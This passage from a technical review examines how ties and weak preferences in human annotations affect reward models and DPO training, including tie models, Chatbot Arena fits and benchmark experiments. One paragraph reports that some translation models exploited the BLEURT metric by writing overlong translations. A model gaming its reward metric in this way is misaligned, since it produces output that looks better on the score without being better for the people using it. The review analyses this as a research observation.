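Forcing a choice therefore either shrinks the reward scale or leaves it correct, depending on how people choose when they would otherwise call a tie. Researchers could test this by asking annotators, after each tie, which response they would pick if they had to. On pairs with a true difference of 1 and a winner known from many other judgments, about 150 answers would usually be enough to tell whether annotators pick the winner 62% or 50% of the time. Researchers could also randomly assign annotators a form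 with or without a tie button. MultiPref always offered ties and HelpSteer2-Preference never did, so neither dataset shows what the same people would have done under the other rule.

The available evidence is indirect. Llama 2's reward model did little better than chance on the "negligibly better" labels, but a stronger reward model might have predicted them more accurately.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotations record no underlying preference. They draw on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people answered political questions almost at random when asked again months later. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes a great deal when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

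In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.

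These 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also report 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and in 20% of these pairs the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The same table gives an average difference of 23.7 points over all the pairs. For both figures to be right, the ratings in the inconsistent 20% would have to differ by at least 58 points on average, far more than the 35 points for identical items, so the overall rate is uncertain.

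Rating responses is a different task from comparing them. Someone who rates more generously on one day than another may still prefer the same one of two responses every time they see them side by side.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, raises the possibility that arbitrary answers lean in one direction. Annotators rated how harmful prompts were, and 16.7% of their ratings of reworded but equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. The limits of the scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if forced choices also lean in one direction, they won't cancel out as coin flips do.

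Annotators may also find two responses hard to compare because the principles they are told to apply conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a tired user asking for health advice, where accuracy, referral to a doctor and reassurance each favor a different answer. A recorded choice doesn't show which principle the annotator put first, or whether the choice was arbitrary. In two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. They also found that reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce how people prioritized the principles, so the choices can't all have been random.

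Others argue that weak preferences are still informative. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a weak preference can be defensible when an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward difference of 1.10. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that weak preferences also help to place other responses. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared the two. A tie between A and B supports the same conclusion, so discarding ties removes evidence about how B compares with C.

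Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. This isn't obviously an improvement for a tie between two greetings. If nobody cares which greeting they get, the two should receive equal rewards, and the tie trains the reward model to do that. Exclusion makes more sense when annotators are forced to choose between the greetings, because the data would then record a preference they don't have.

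### Tie models fitted to Arena votes

Chatbot Arena has far more votes than MultiPref, so researchers have used it to test the tie models. Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao-Kupper model, the Davidson model, and Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half-wins to 1,374,996 votes on 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes.

With a single tie parameter, the Rao-Kupper model fitted slightly better than Davidson's, with an average log loss of 1.0095 per vote compared with 1.0100. Predicting the overall shares of wins, losses and ties for every pair of chatbots would give a loss of about 1.05, so the gap between the two models is only about 1% of either's improvement over that baseline. On held-out data, the Rao-Kupper model's typical error in the number of ties per pair was 67.4, compared with 70.0 for Davidson's. These results give little reason to choose one model over the other.

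Both models were poor at predicting which chatbots would tie. For votes that ended in ties, the Rao-Kupper model predicted a tie probability barely above the overall share of ties. Adding ten tie parameters per chatbot cut its error in the number of ties from 103.5 to 23.1 on the training data and from 67.4 to 32.1 on held-out data. With 20 parameters per chatbot, the training error fell to 16.8 but the held-out error rose to 66.4, a clear sign of overfitting. The paper's headline improvement of two orders of magnitude seems to refer to each chatbot's overall rates, which are much easier to match than the results of individual pairs.

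Bradley-Terry with half-wins had a smaller error for wins (29.7) than the two standard tie models, Rao-Kupper (48.2) and Davidson (51.0). Ameli and colleagues warn against concluding from this that Bradley-Terry is the better model, because it predicts only two outcomes and they measured its error against counts that included the half-wins. A fairer test would compare all the models only on untied votes, using P₁/(P₁ + P₂) as the tie models' prediction.

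The choice hardly affected the ranking. Across all 30 fitted versions, any two rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.96, meaning they agreed on the order of at least about 98% of chatbot pairs. In a reward model, the differences between scores also have to be the right size, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

### A benchmark study where simple rules fitted better

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) reached a more negative result for the Davidson model, but it compared machine-learning algorithms and used no human judges. Wainer ran 16 classification algorithms on 132 datasets. On each dataset, the more accurate of two algorithms won, unless the difference was small compared with the variation between test runs, in which case the result was a tie.

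Wainer then compared the Davidson model with three simpler rules: discarding ties, splitting them, and giving each side a full win. On the full data, the 90% prediction intervals contained 85% of the observed results with discarding, 92% with splitting and 95% with full wins, but only 38% with Davidson's model. WAIC, another measure of fit, also favored the simpler rules by a wide margin. The WAIC comparison may be unfair, since Davidson's model also has to predict the ties, but the model's low interval coverage shows that it fit the data poorly.

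A mistake in the paper's formulas may have contributed to the poor fit. The paper labels one expression as the probability of winning given that there is no tie, but the denominator includes the tie term, so the expression is the probability of winning among all comparisons. A program that applied it to the untied results would predict too few wins for both sides. Wainer calls the poor fit unexpected and doesn't suggest this explanation.

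Another possible cause is the single tie parameter. On one easy dataset, four of five algorithms reached 100% accuracy and therefore tied, although one of them was much weaker than the others overall. Davidson's model bases the probability of a tie on the algorithms' strengths and does not account for easy datasets.

Splitting a tie was also closer to giving both algorithms a full win in this study than it sounds, because Wainer rounded half-wins up. If two algorithms tied only once, splitting gave each of them a full win.

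### What Arena draws say about chatbots and responses

Easy questions cause the same problem on Chatbot Arena, according to Tang and colleagues. They examined 106,000 votes on text chatbots, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that process images. In each dataset, 30% to 40% of the votes were ties.

They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a draw when the estimated chances of winning were close. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws. Accuracy, with draws included, rose by an average of 3.0% in relative terms for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Bradley-Terry on the search data, it rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of random votes made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from fewer updates.

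Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly don't mean the chatbots are equally able. But the gain from skipping draws could also come from how the rating systems score them. Their Bradley-Terry version gives each side a full win for a draw, and Elo gives each side half a win. Both rules shrink the differences between ratings if voters follow either tie model, so skipping draws could help even if draws carry information. TrueSkill has a separate outcome for draws and gained the least, which fits this explanation. But Glicko-2, which has no such outcome, gained only slightly more.

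Draws became less common only for the largest tenth of rating gaps, where they fell by 4% to 11%. This weak link may also have another explanation, since the tie models don't predict a strong effect for modest gaps. If equal chatbots draw 35% of the time, the Davidson model predicts a draw rate of 34% at a gap of 100 Elo points and 32% at 200. The Rao-Kupper model predicts 33% and 26%. A nearly flat draw rate is therefore compatible with the Davidson model, unless most of the gaps were large.

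The higher draw rate on the easiest questions also has two possible explanations. Voters may be readier to call a draw on these questions, or the responses may be closer in quality. A modest difference in quality would be enough to explain the higher rate. Rao-Kupper judges who tie equal responses 48% of the time would tie responses with a true difference of 1.3 only 35% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 1.37, the same as Tang and colleagues found for the easiest questions. If the second explanation is right, a reward model could use one tie parameter for all questions, because the responses' rewards would account for the extra ties.

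Arena ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because they describe whole chatbots and average over many prompts. Two chatbots with equal ratings may give responses of very different quality to each prompt, with each chatbot better half the time. Suppose the true difference between their responses is always 2, in one direction or the other, and the voters are Rao-Kupper judges with θ = 3. These voters would declare a tie 25% of the time. Someone who fitted the model to the chatbots would take this as the tie rate for equal responses and estimate θ = 1.65. Training a reward model with that value would overstate how strongly each tie indicates equal quality. To estimate θ for responses, researchers need several judgments of the same pair, as in MultiPref.

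## Training experiments with reward models

Several research groups have trained reward models to compare ways of using ties or weak preferences, and they mostly judge the results by accuracy, which misses some of the errors that ties can cause. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, gives a reward model a better and a worse response to each prompt and counts how often the better one gets the higher reward. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged, although it has the same effect on the language model as dividing β by 10. Two equally good responses can't form a test pair, because neither would be the right choice, so a reward model could give one of them 10 more than the other and still score 100%.

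### Half-labels as unbiased estimates

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "same as" becomes 0.5, "worse" becomes 0, and slight preferences fall in between. Z then serves as the target probability in the soft-label loss given earlier for DPO, with Δ in place of the margin, so a tie gets the splitting loss. They justify this by assuming only that the average Z for a pair equals the share of the whole population that would prefer the first response. They compare this to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were far off, but they averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. To make the assumption more realistic, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the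 first response.

The assumption implies that adding a tie button doesn't change the average label. This is true if people who don't have the button choose at random when they would have called a tie. If they follow a slight preference instead, labeling ties as one half shrinks the reward scale, as in the earlier comparison of forced choices.

Under their assumption, Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer grades never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A forced choice on a tied pair is like the label 0.5 plus the noise of a coin flip, and removing that noise leaves a model less to overfit. With unlimited data, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model. The proof also covers DPO, which uses the same loss. But they don't show how large the benefit is, and they compare a tie with a forced choice on the same pair, not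 with discarding the pair.

The experiments used simulated annotators to measure the benefit. For each of about 77,000 pairs from a public dataset that records only winners, a reward model with 27 billion parameters estimated the probability z that one response is better. Labels were then drawn from these probabilities. When z is above 0.5, a three-level label is a win for that response with probability 2z − 1 and a tie otherwise. A Llama model with one billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion were each trained five times on each kind of label. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

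| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The probability z itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding ties accounts for most of the improvement. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, however, the accuracies for all four kinds of label were within 0.6 points of each other for each model. With a hinge loss instead of a logistic loss, adding ties raised Llama's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.4 points.

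When the simulated annotators can call a tie, they always do so for equal responses, and they never prefer the worse of two unequal ones. At a reward difference of 1, they call a tie 54% of the time and pick the better response 46% of the time. Allowing ties there cuts the variance of the labels by a factor of 3.2 compared with forced choices. For the Rao-Kupper and Davidson judges of the earlier sections, half-labels cut it only by a factor of about 2, so ties from people would probably help less. The labeling model also led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and finer labels carry more information from that model.

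### Replacing decisive pairs with ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and log loss on held-out pairs.

| Share of ties | Llama: accuracy | Llama: loss | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
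| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

The paper concludes that including a certain proportion of ties helps, but accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend as that proportion rose from 0% to 75%. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points when the training data included both tied and untied pairs, but the standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.8 points. Training on ties alone failed, as expected, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

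Surprisingly, accuracy held up when ties replaced three quarters of the decisive pairs. The ties may have carried useful information, or the remaining 8,192 decisive pairs may have been enough by themselves. Liu, Pan and colleagues expect that dropping the ties would make the results worse, but they didn't test this by training a model on the 8,192 pairs alone.

Ties had a much larger effect on the loss. A model that gives all responses equal rewards has a loss of 0.69. Gemma trained without ties had a loss of 6.48, even though it ordered more than 93% of the held-out pairs correctly. Whatever labels the researchers used for this measurement, a loss that high requires an average reward difference of at least 5.8. At that difference, Bradley-Terry gives the response with the higher reward a 99.7% chance of winning. The likely cause is that the decisive labels in this experiment always agreed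 with the labeling model. When the worse response never wins, little except the end of training stops the reward differences from growing. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties reduced the loss to 0.60. The main benefit of the ties may therefore have been a more reasonable reward scale, which accuracy doesn't measure.

(These losses don't seem comparable with those in the experiment on label levels. There, a Llama model trained on the probabilities themselves had a loss of 0.57, well above the 0.33 in this table, so the researchers probably used different labels for the two measurements.)

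Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao-Kupper model unnecessarily complicated for reward models, though they didn't train a reward model with it for comparison. They argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties, that the threshold is one more setting to tune, and that five grades would require several thresholds. But the threshold also determines how strongly a tie pulls the two rewards together, so it matters even when predicting ties isn't a goal. A symmetric model with five grades needs only two thresholds, and training can estimate both.

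### Weak preferences in HelpSteer2

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, so their comparison of losses is about weak preferences, not ties. Their 6,766 training pairs have a preference strength m of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They trained Bradley-Terry models with three losses:

- Plain: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
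- Scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

They also trained regression models to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators gave each response separately. In the first round, all the models started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In the second, the Bradley-Terry models started from the finished regression model instead. The table shows scores on RewardBench.

| Loss | Started from Llama | Started from the regression model |
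|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |

The margin and scaled losses use the same preference strengths but treat weak preferences differently. At the start of training, when Δ is near zero, the gradient on Δ from a slight preference is 77% as large as from a strong one under the margin loss, but only a third as large under the scaled loss. Weak preferences are the labels most likely to be wrong, which may explain why the scaled loss did better.

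At a preference strength of zero, the scaled loss would give a tie no weight, which is the same as discarding it. Regression is more like splitting, because two responses rated 3 have the same target and training pulls their rewards together. The two methods scored 92.7 and 93.0 on RewardBench, a difference of roughly nine of its 2,985 tasks. This gives no sign that either treatment is much better, though the methods also differ in their labels and in the rest of the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it, including preference strength. When they used the three Bradley-Terry losses for DPO, scores on the Arena Hard benchmark ranged only from 52.6 to 52.9.

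The reward scales differed much more than the accuracies. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4. The best Bradley-Terry model, which the researchers improved further by extrapolating its weights, scored 94.1 on RewardBench and gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. Some of that range reflects differences between prompts, which don't affect the language model's choice between responses. Still, a developer who swapped one reward model for the other and kept the same β could get a very different language model.

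### Learning from the order of preference strengths

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses preference strengths without assigning numbers to them. It sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and places an anchor with a fixed value of zero at the end. It then fits the Plackett-Luce model to this ranking, with each comparison's reward difference, winner minus loser, as its score. If the first of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, the likelihood is

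exp(Δ₁)/(exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1) × exp(Δ₂)/(exp(Δ₂) + 1).

The anchor contributes the 1 in each denominator. With a single comparison, only exp(Δ)/(exp(Δ) + 1) remains, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The Plackett-Luce formula is the same as the Cox partial likelihood, so two comparisons with equal strength cause the same problem as two deaths on the same day in survival analysis. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this problem by putting such comparisons into separate rankings. The exact method or Efron's method could have kept them in the same ranking.

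ResponseRank was tested on MultiPref, where each pair has four annotations. One annotation per pair was drawn at random as the label, and the pair was dropped if that annotation was a tie. Each method was then used to train an eight-billion-parameter reward model 30 times. The table shows average scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Method | Source of the preference strengths | Score |
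|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank | Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| ResponseRank | The annotator's own rating, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank | Time the annotator took | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank | Random numbers | 47.7 |

With 70% of the training data, the version that used agreement scored 53.1, slightly above Bradley-Terry with all of it. The claim that ResponseRank needs about 30% fewer pairs is based on this result. But measuring agreement takes four annotations per pair, so 70% of the pairs require 2.8 times as many annotations as the Bradley-Terry model used. Kaufmann and colleagues present agreement as a proof of concept for what a good measure of strength could do. The annotator's own rating takes much less work to collect, but its gain of 0.6 points was not statistically significant.

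Ties also affect these results by lowering a pair's place in the ranking, even though none of them serves as a label. To calculate agreement, the researchers add up the preferences for the chosen response, subtract those for the other, and divide by the total number of annotations, including ties. Four clear preferences for the same response give an agreement of 1, while two such preferences and two ties give 0.5. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future versions could also use tied pairs directly, as signs of a small difference.

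They also tried agreement as a soft label in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. This raised the score by 0.5 points, and a version based on the average preference lowered it by 0.4, but neither change was statistically significant. Graded labels helped much more in Liu, Pan and colleagues' simulation. Soft labels may have had little effect here because they have to be close to the right probability, and four annotations give only a rough estimate of it, whereas a ranking needs only the right order.

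In simulations with known rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the true and fitted sizes of reward differences. It was 0.50 to 0.53 for Bradley-Terry and 0.56 to 0.68 for ResponseRank, depending on how they simulated the choices and response times. This is evidence that ResponseRank estimates the relative sizes of differences more accurately. The correlation doesn't measure whether the overall reward scale is right, because doubling every fitted difference leaves it unchanged.

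### A direct comparison with ties from an exact oracle

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) compared discarding ties with giving them half-labels, keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained world models, which predict what happens next in an environment, and used no reward model. Their loss was the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the log-probability of a predicted step in place of the reward.

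The labels came from a program, or oracle, with access to the true next state. It picks whichever of two predictions is closer to that state and records a tie when both are equally far off. Each of the three simulated puzzles had 10,000 labels. The situations to compare were chosen either uniformly or with RENEW, which favors situations where the model is uncertain. The table shows the average prediction error over five runs, where lower is better.

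| Puzzle | Choice of situations | Ties discarded | Half-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Uniform | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | Uniform | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | RENEW | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Uniform | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | RENEW | 0.078 | 0.085 |

Half-labels did better than discarding ties in three of six cases and worse in two, and the confidence intervals overlap in all six. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to this choice, and they keep discarding ties as the default.

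This doesn't show that the choice is unimportant for human preferences. People may call a tie because they overlooked a small difference, got tired or couldn't check the answers, and none of this applies to the oracle. Some of the oracle's ties may also have had no effect on training, because when both predictions for the same action are the same next state, the world model gives them equal probability whatever its weights are, and a half-label doesn't change those weights. By contrast, a reward model can give very different rewards to two different responses that people call a tie, and a half-label would then pull those rewards together.

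### Testing rewards for equally correct answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a Ties subset to test for the problem that pairwise accuracy misses. It has 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score is a weighted combination of two measures: whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

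Suppose a reward model scores "red" 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5, where only "brown" is incorrect. Both correct answers score above the incorrect one, so the model's pairwise accuracy is perfect. But it fails the second measure, because the gap between the two correct answers is 2, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.5. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to say "red" more than it would learn to avoid wrong answers.

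The test compares one gap with another, so it doesn't measure the reward scale. A model can pass it and still have a harmful preference between equal answers. For example, a model that gives red 2.5, green 2 and brown 0 passes easily, but with β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of red against green by exp(5), or about 148.

The table shows some results from 2025. LMUnit and Claude are language models used as judges, and the others are trained reward models.

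| Model | Average over all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

Malik and colleagues trained their own models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with a recorded winner. Their score of 88.3 therefore shows that a reward model can learn to treat equal answers similarly without any special handling of ties. The training data made a large difference. Models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. To measure the effect of a method for handling ties, researchers would have to keep the base model and the pairs fixed. The closest existing result comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, whose agreement-based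 version of ResponseRank improved on Bradley-Terry in the Ties subset, as well as in Safety and Math.

It is unclear how much a better Ties score improves the final language model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as math and coding. Average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on these tasks, but the correlation for Ties was lower. They note that none of the tasks directly tests the skill that Ties measures. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment with 17 reward models, those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as they suited the language model being trained. ResponseRank's improvement from 52.6 to 55.6 falls within that range.

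Results from 2026 add little to this picture. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), standard reward models built on Qwen3 scored only 5.5 on Ties with 0.6 billion parameters and 6.1 with 1.7 billion. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the subset out because its judges pick a single best response. *VERA* (2026) includes the subset but also has its judges select answers, and it warns that its results aren't comparable with published scores, which account for reward margins. A judge that only selects an answer gives no rewards, so there is no margin between two correct answers to measure.

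## Training experiments with DPO

A reward model's accuracy is weak evidence of how a language model trained on it will behave. DPO trains the language model directly, so researchers can measure the quality of its answers and its KL divergence from the reference model. Chen et al. and Guo et al. trained models using DPO on data with and without ties, and compared them with models trained using versions of DPO that give ties their own probability.

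### Translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues had no ties from human annotators, so they constructed some. For translation into English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a human one. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a tied pair. This gave them about 16,000 pairs of each kind from Chinese and 800 of each from French. For summarization, they used TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons. They trained a DPO model on all of it, then relabeled the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as a tie. These pairs made up 15.3% of the data.

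The researchers trained ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone and on the clear and tied pairs together. They trained DPO-RK and DPO-D on the clear and tied pairs together. For ordinary DPO, one response in each tied pair was listed as the winner. The table shows the best score over many values of β, with the lowest KL divergence that produced it in brackets. Translation scores are BLEURT. Summarization scores are the share of 256 summaries that a reward model preferred to human-written ones.

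| Task | Before DPO | DPO, clear pairs | DPO, clear and tied | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.6 | 67.1 (29.0) | 66.6 (18.2) | 67.1 (11.7) | 67.1 (13.3) |
| French | 74.8 | 76.5 (10.7) | 76.4 (8.5) | 76.6 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) |
| Summarization | 37.5% | 71.5% (57.1) | 69.5% (70.7) | 68.0% (12.5) | 71.5% (54.1) |

(The table leaves out one Chinese model, which scored 67.7 by writing repetitive translations three times as long as the human ones.)

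Adding ties with listed winners slightly lowered the best score of ordinary DPO on all three tasks. On the Chinese task, DPO gained 5.0 points over the starting model with ties and 5.5 without them. Each result comes from a single run with the same random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

Adding ties had a larger effect on KL divergence than on BLEURT. On Chinese with β = 0.7, adding them to ordinary DPO reduced the divergence from 44.1 to 13.3, while BLEURT fell only from 66.7 to 66.4. A shorter training run can't explain the result, because the model trained on twice as many pairs and still stayed closer to the reference model. The French results were less consistent, with ties increasing the divergence at β = 0.5 and 0.7.

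Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO-RK and DPO-D perform about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs while staying closer to the reference model. The summarization results support this best. At a KL divergence of about 6, DPO trained on clear pairs won 59.0% of comparisons and DPO-RK won 65.6%. At a divergence of 10 to 12, they won 63.7% and 68.0%. With 256 summaries, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so neither gap is convincing by itself, but similar gaps appear at other levels of divergence.

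The evidence from translation is weaker. On Chinese, the tests of DPO on clear pairs stopped at β = 1.55, which gave the best score but still had a divergence of 29.0. A larger β might have kept that score with less divergence. Where the ranges of divergence overlap, neither tie-aware method consistently scores higher. On French, the best scores of all four methods are within 0.2 points of each other, at similar divergence.

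Low KL divergence also doesn't guarantee good translations. Chen and colleagues describe some models as exploiting BLEURT, because their translations were more than 1.5 times as long as the human ones and scored below the starting model's on COMET, another automatic measure. They suggest that a large KL divergence is a good indicator of this problem. But on French, DPO-RK with β = 1.2 met both criteria with a divergence of only 11.8. Its translations were 1.57 times as long as the human ones and scored 0.6 points below the starting model's on COMET.

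### A half-label comparison within the results

Chen and colleagues didn't report any runs with half-labels, but their DPO-D runs are effectively half-label runs. For example, as explained earlier, DPO-D with ν = 1 and β = 0.4 is nearly the same as half-label DPO with β = 0.2.

Nine of the DPO-D runs have counterparts in ordinary DPO at half the β, which lets us compare three ways of treating the same ties: discarding them, listing one response as the winner, and giving them half-labels. Each cell shows the score, with the KL divergence in brackets.

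| Task and β | Discard | Listed winner | Half-label (DPO-D at 2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 0.1 | 67.7 (174) | 66.0 (51) | 66.6 (43) |
| Chinese, 0.2 | 66.2 (68) | 66.6 (36) | 67.1 (17) |
| Chinese, 0.3 | 66.4 (63) | 66.6 (26) | 66.9 (27) |
| Chinese, 0.4 | 66.4 (56) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (13) |
| Chinese, 0.5 | 66.5 (51) | 66.4 (15) | 67.0 (10) |
| French, 0.5 | 76.2 (17) | 76.3 (22) | 76.6 (10) |
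| Summarization, 0.025 | 67.9% (97) | 63.7% (88) | 64.8% (82) |
| Summarization, 0.05 | 70.3% (60) | 63.3% (35) | 71.5% (54) |
| Summarization, 0.1 | 62.5% (27) | 57.4% (17) | 66.0% (39) |

Half-labels scored higher than listed winners in all nine rows and higher than discarding ties in seven. One of the two exceptions is the model with the overlong translations. This is better evidence for half-labels than a comparison at the same nominal β, because the loss on the clear pairs is the same in all three columns. But it doesn't show that half-labels raise the best achievable score. DPO on clear pairs also reached 67.1 on Chinese and 71.5% on summarization once β was high enough or low enough, so the ties may mainly change which β works best.

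Training with listed winners may have worked less well on Chinese because those labels include BLEURT's errors. BLEURT can reward overlong translations, and when two translations are nearly equal in quality, a small error of this kind can decide the winner. For β between 0.2 and 0.4, the models trained with listed winners wrote translations 20% to 30% longer than the human ones. Translations were 9% to 13% longer when the models were trained without ties, and 10% to 11% longer when they were trained with half-labels.

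In summarization, noise seems a more likely cause than a consistent bias. As a check, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained ordinary DPO again with β = 0.3. The win rate was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the tied pairs, the win rate was 63.7%.

Ordinary DPO did 1.2 to 7.0 percentage points better without the small-margin pairs at all six values of β that the researchers tried both ways. However, the description of the method doesn't make clear whether the "minimal" margin is the one closest to zero or the most negative one. If it is the most negative, many of the supposed ties could be pairs on which the first DPO model disagreed with the human label, and the experiment would measure the effect of wrong labels more than the effect of ties.

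### Margins on new pairs

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their Chinese translation models could recognize new ties. They built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs from another set of sentences, and for each pair they predicted the most likely of the three outcomes. The Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3 predicts a tie when the margin is between −0.85 and 0.85, while the Davidson model with ν = 1 predicts one when the margin is between −1.39 and 1.39.

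With β = 0.1 and the Rao-Kupper rule, DPO trained on clear pairs classified 60.1% of pairs correctly, including 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of ties. Adding ties with listed winners to the training data raised overall accuracy to 67.0%. DPO-RK reached 73.1%, with 74.5% on clear pairs and 71.7% on ties. Under the Davidson rule, overall accuracy was 65.3% for DPO trained on clear pairs, 71.0% with ties added, and 73.8% for DPO-D.

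These rules favor models with small margins, because a model that is overconfident on all pairs will rarely predict a tie. A fairer test would choose the cutoff separately for each model. Another option is to divide the average margin on clear pairs by the standard deviation of the margins on tied pairs. A higher ratio means the model separates the two kinds of pair better, and the ratio stays the same if every margin is multiplied by a constant.

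| Training | Mean margin, clear pairs (β = 0.1) | Standard deviation, tied pairs (β = 0.1) | Ratio (β = 0.1) | Ratio (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 8.2 | 13.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DPO-RK | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| DPO-D | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

By this measure, ordinary DPO didn't get better at separating ties from clear pairs when its training data included ties with listed winners. Its margins shrank on both kinds of pair. DPO-RK and DPO-D did learn to separate them, which suggests that they did more than shrink the margins on all pairs.

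The standard deviation of 13.2 also shows how strongly DPO can prefer one of two equal answers when it has never trained on ties. At β = 0.1, a margin of 13.2 means that training multiplied the odds between two translations with nearly equal scores by exp(132). But these are averages over one model per setting, and the first-row model at β = 0.1 is the one that wrote overly long translations. The ratios at β = 1 are therefore a better comparison, and the tie-aware methods still lead there.

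### Ties between correct answers

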